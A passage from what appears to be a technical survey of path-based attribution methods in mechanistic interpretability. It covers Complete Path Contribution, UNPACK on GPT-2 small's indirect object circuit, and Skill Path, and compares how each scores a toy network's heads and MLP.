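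The contribution of 0 is the average of two opposite effects of $a$. Removing $a$ from the full network lowers $d$ from 3 to 2, so its effect there is 1. Adding it to a network in which $b$ is 0 lowers $d$ from 0 to −1, so its effect there is −1. Likewise, the contribution of each path in the table is the average of its noising and denoising results. Liu and colleagues point out that in this network the contributions equal the Shapley values, which average a path's effect over all combinations of the other paths. Path patching in the full network gives a different result because it measures the effect in only one combination.

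To find the $k$ strongest paths without checking them all, the search builds paths one unit at a time. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper limit on how strong any completion could be, and it always extends the path with the highest limit. Once a finished path is at least as strong as the highest remaining limit, no remaining path can beat it. In a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons each and about $10^{28}$ paths, the search ran in reasonable time on a laptop. The time grew roughly in proportion to $k$, though this isn't guaranteed for every network.

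Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, one neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because strong positive and negative paths among its 16,384 onward paths cancelled out. They also found opposing effects between pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer. In a language model, the straight line from baseline to input would pass through embeddings that match no real token, so the average would include states the model never normally enters.

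### Tracing contributions backwards with UNPACK

UNPACK, which Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, introduced, was made for language models. It needs one forward pass and no gradients, patches or corrupted prompt. It starts from each component's direct contribution to the logit and repeatedly divides that credit among the earlier components responsible for it:

1. For an attention head, it divides the credit among the tokens the head attended to. It then divides each share among the earlier components that supplied the query, key and value.
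2. For an MLP, it divides the credit among the active neurons, and then among the earlier components that activated each neuron.
3. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

UNPACK produces a list of signed paths, each labelled by whether it enters a head through the query, key or value. In GPT-2 small, the token "Mary" (or its equivalent) received the most credit on 97 of 100 indirect object prompts. When UNPACK followed only the keys, that fell to 21.

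The researchers then started the trace from particular heads to test whether it recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by patching. The top 100 inputs to the name movers' queries included S-inhibition heads in every case. The top 100 inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values included duplicate-token heads in 95% of cases, and those to the induction heads' keys included previous-token heads in 98%.

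It also suggests a role for the first MLP, which the original study left unexplained. On one prompt, the strongest path into the values of S-inhibition head 8.6 ran from the second mention of the subject through the first MLP. That fits the large effect of removing this MLP, but the researchers did not confirm it by patching the path.

MLPs and early heads can receive a lot of credit just because many paths pass through them. The expected heads stood out only when the researchers already knew whether to look at queries, keys or values. Giving queries, keys and values a third of the credit each is also a choice, not something the model determines. All the tests used the indirect object task.

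### Paths that recur across prompts

The methods so far score paths on one prompt or a set of matched pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for paths that recur wherever GPT-2 small uses a general skill, such as continuing a repeated pattern. They first split what an MLP does with the attention output from what it does with the rest of the stream:

$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x)+x)=\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x))+\text{mlp}(x)+\text{Cps}(x).$$

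The compensation term $\text{Cps}$ is what remains after the first two terms, so the equation is always exact. But it contains the interaction between the two inputs, which the paths leave out. If an MLP responds only when both inputs are present, its whole effect is in the compensation term.

They next use ACDC to find circuits for many groups of samples. A path counts towards a skill if it often appears in circuits for the original text but not in circuits for altered versions that lack the skill, so the score measures how often the path appears rather than how large its effect is.

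Removing the paths for a skill almost always changed the model's answer. In an earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), removing between 325 and 622 skill paths left at most 8% of answers unchanged, while removing 500 random paths left 18 to 30% unchanged. The skill paths matter more, but removing that many paths of any kind does severe damage. Removing the paths for one skill also destroyed performance on the others. The researchers take this as a sign that complex skills build on simpler ones, but general damage to the model would produce much the same result.

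### Contribution and causal effect

An earlier example shows how these methods can disagree even without estimation error. Two heads each write 1, an MLP responds with $2\times\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)=2$, and the logit is the sum of all three outputs, 4. Removing one head lowers the logit by 3 if the other head is present and by 1 if it is not. The table applies each method's rule to one head, with zero as the baseline. Where a method divides credit among inputs, the calculation ignores the MLP's threshold.

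| Method | What it scores | How it treats MLPs | Score for one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, EAP | A component or connection, with everything after it | Usually as one block | 3 (clean) or 1 (corrupted) |
| EAP-IG | The same | Usually as one block | 2 |
| Attribution graphs | Chains of features | Replaced by sparse features | Half of the total influence |
| Complete Path Contribution | Chains of units from input to output | Can follow single neurons | 2 |
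| UNPACK | Chains of heads and MLPs | Divides credit among neurons | 2 |
| *Skill Path* | Chains that recur across samples | Splits the inputs and adds a compensation term | 1, with 2 more in the compensation term |

Crediting each head with 2 is a reasonable way to divide the logit, since the two heads then account for all 4. But removing a single head never lowers the logit by 2, so finding out what would happen without a head still requires a patch.

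The scores can still make patching practical. Kramár and colleagues patch components in order of their attribution patching scores, highest first. They then patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how large an effect they could have missed.
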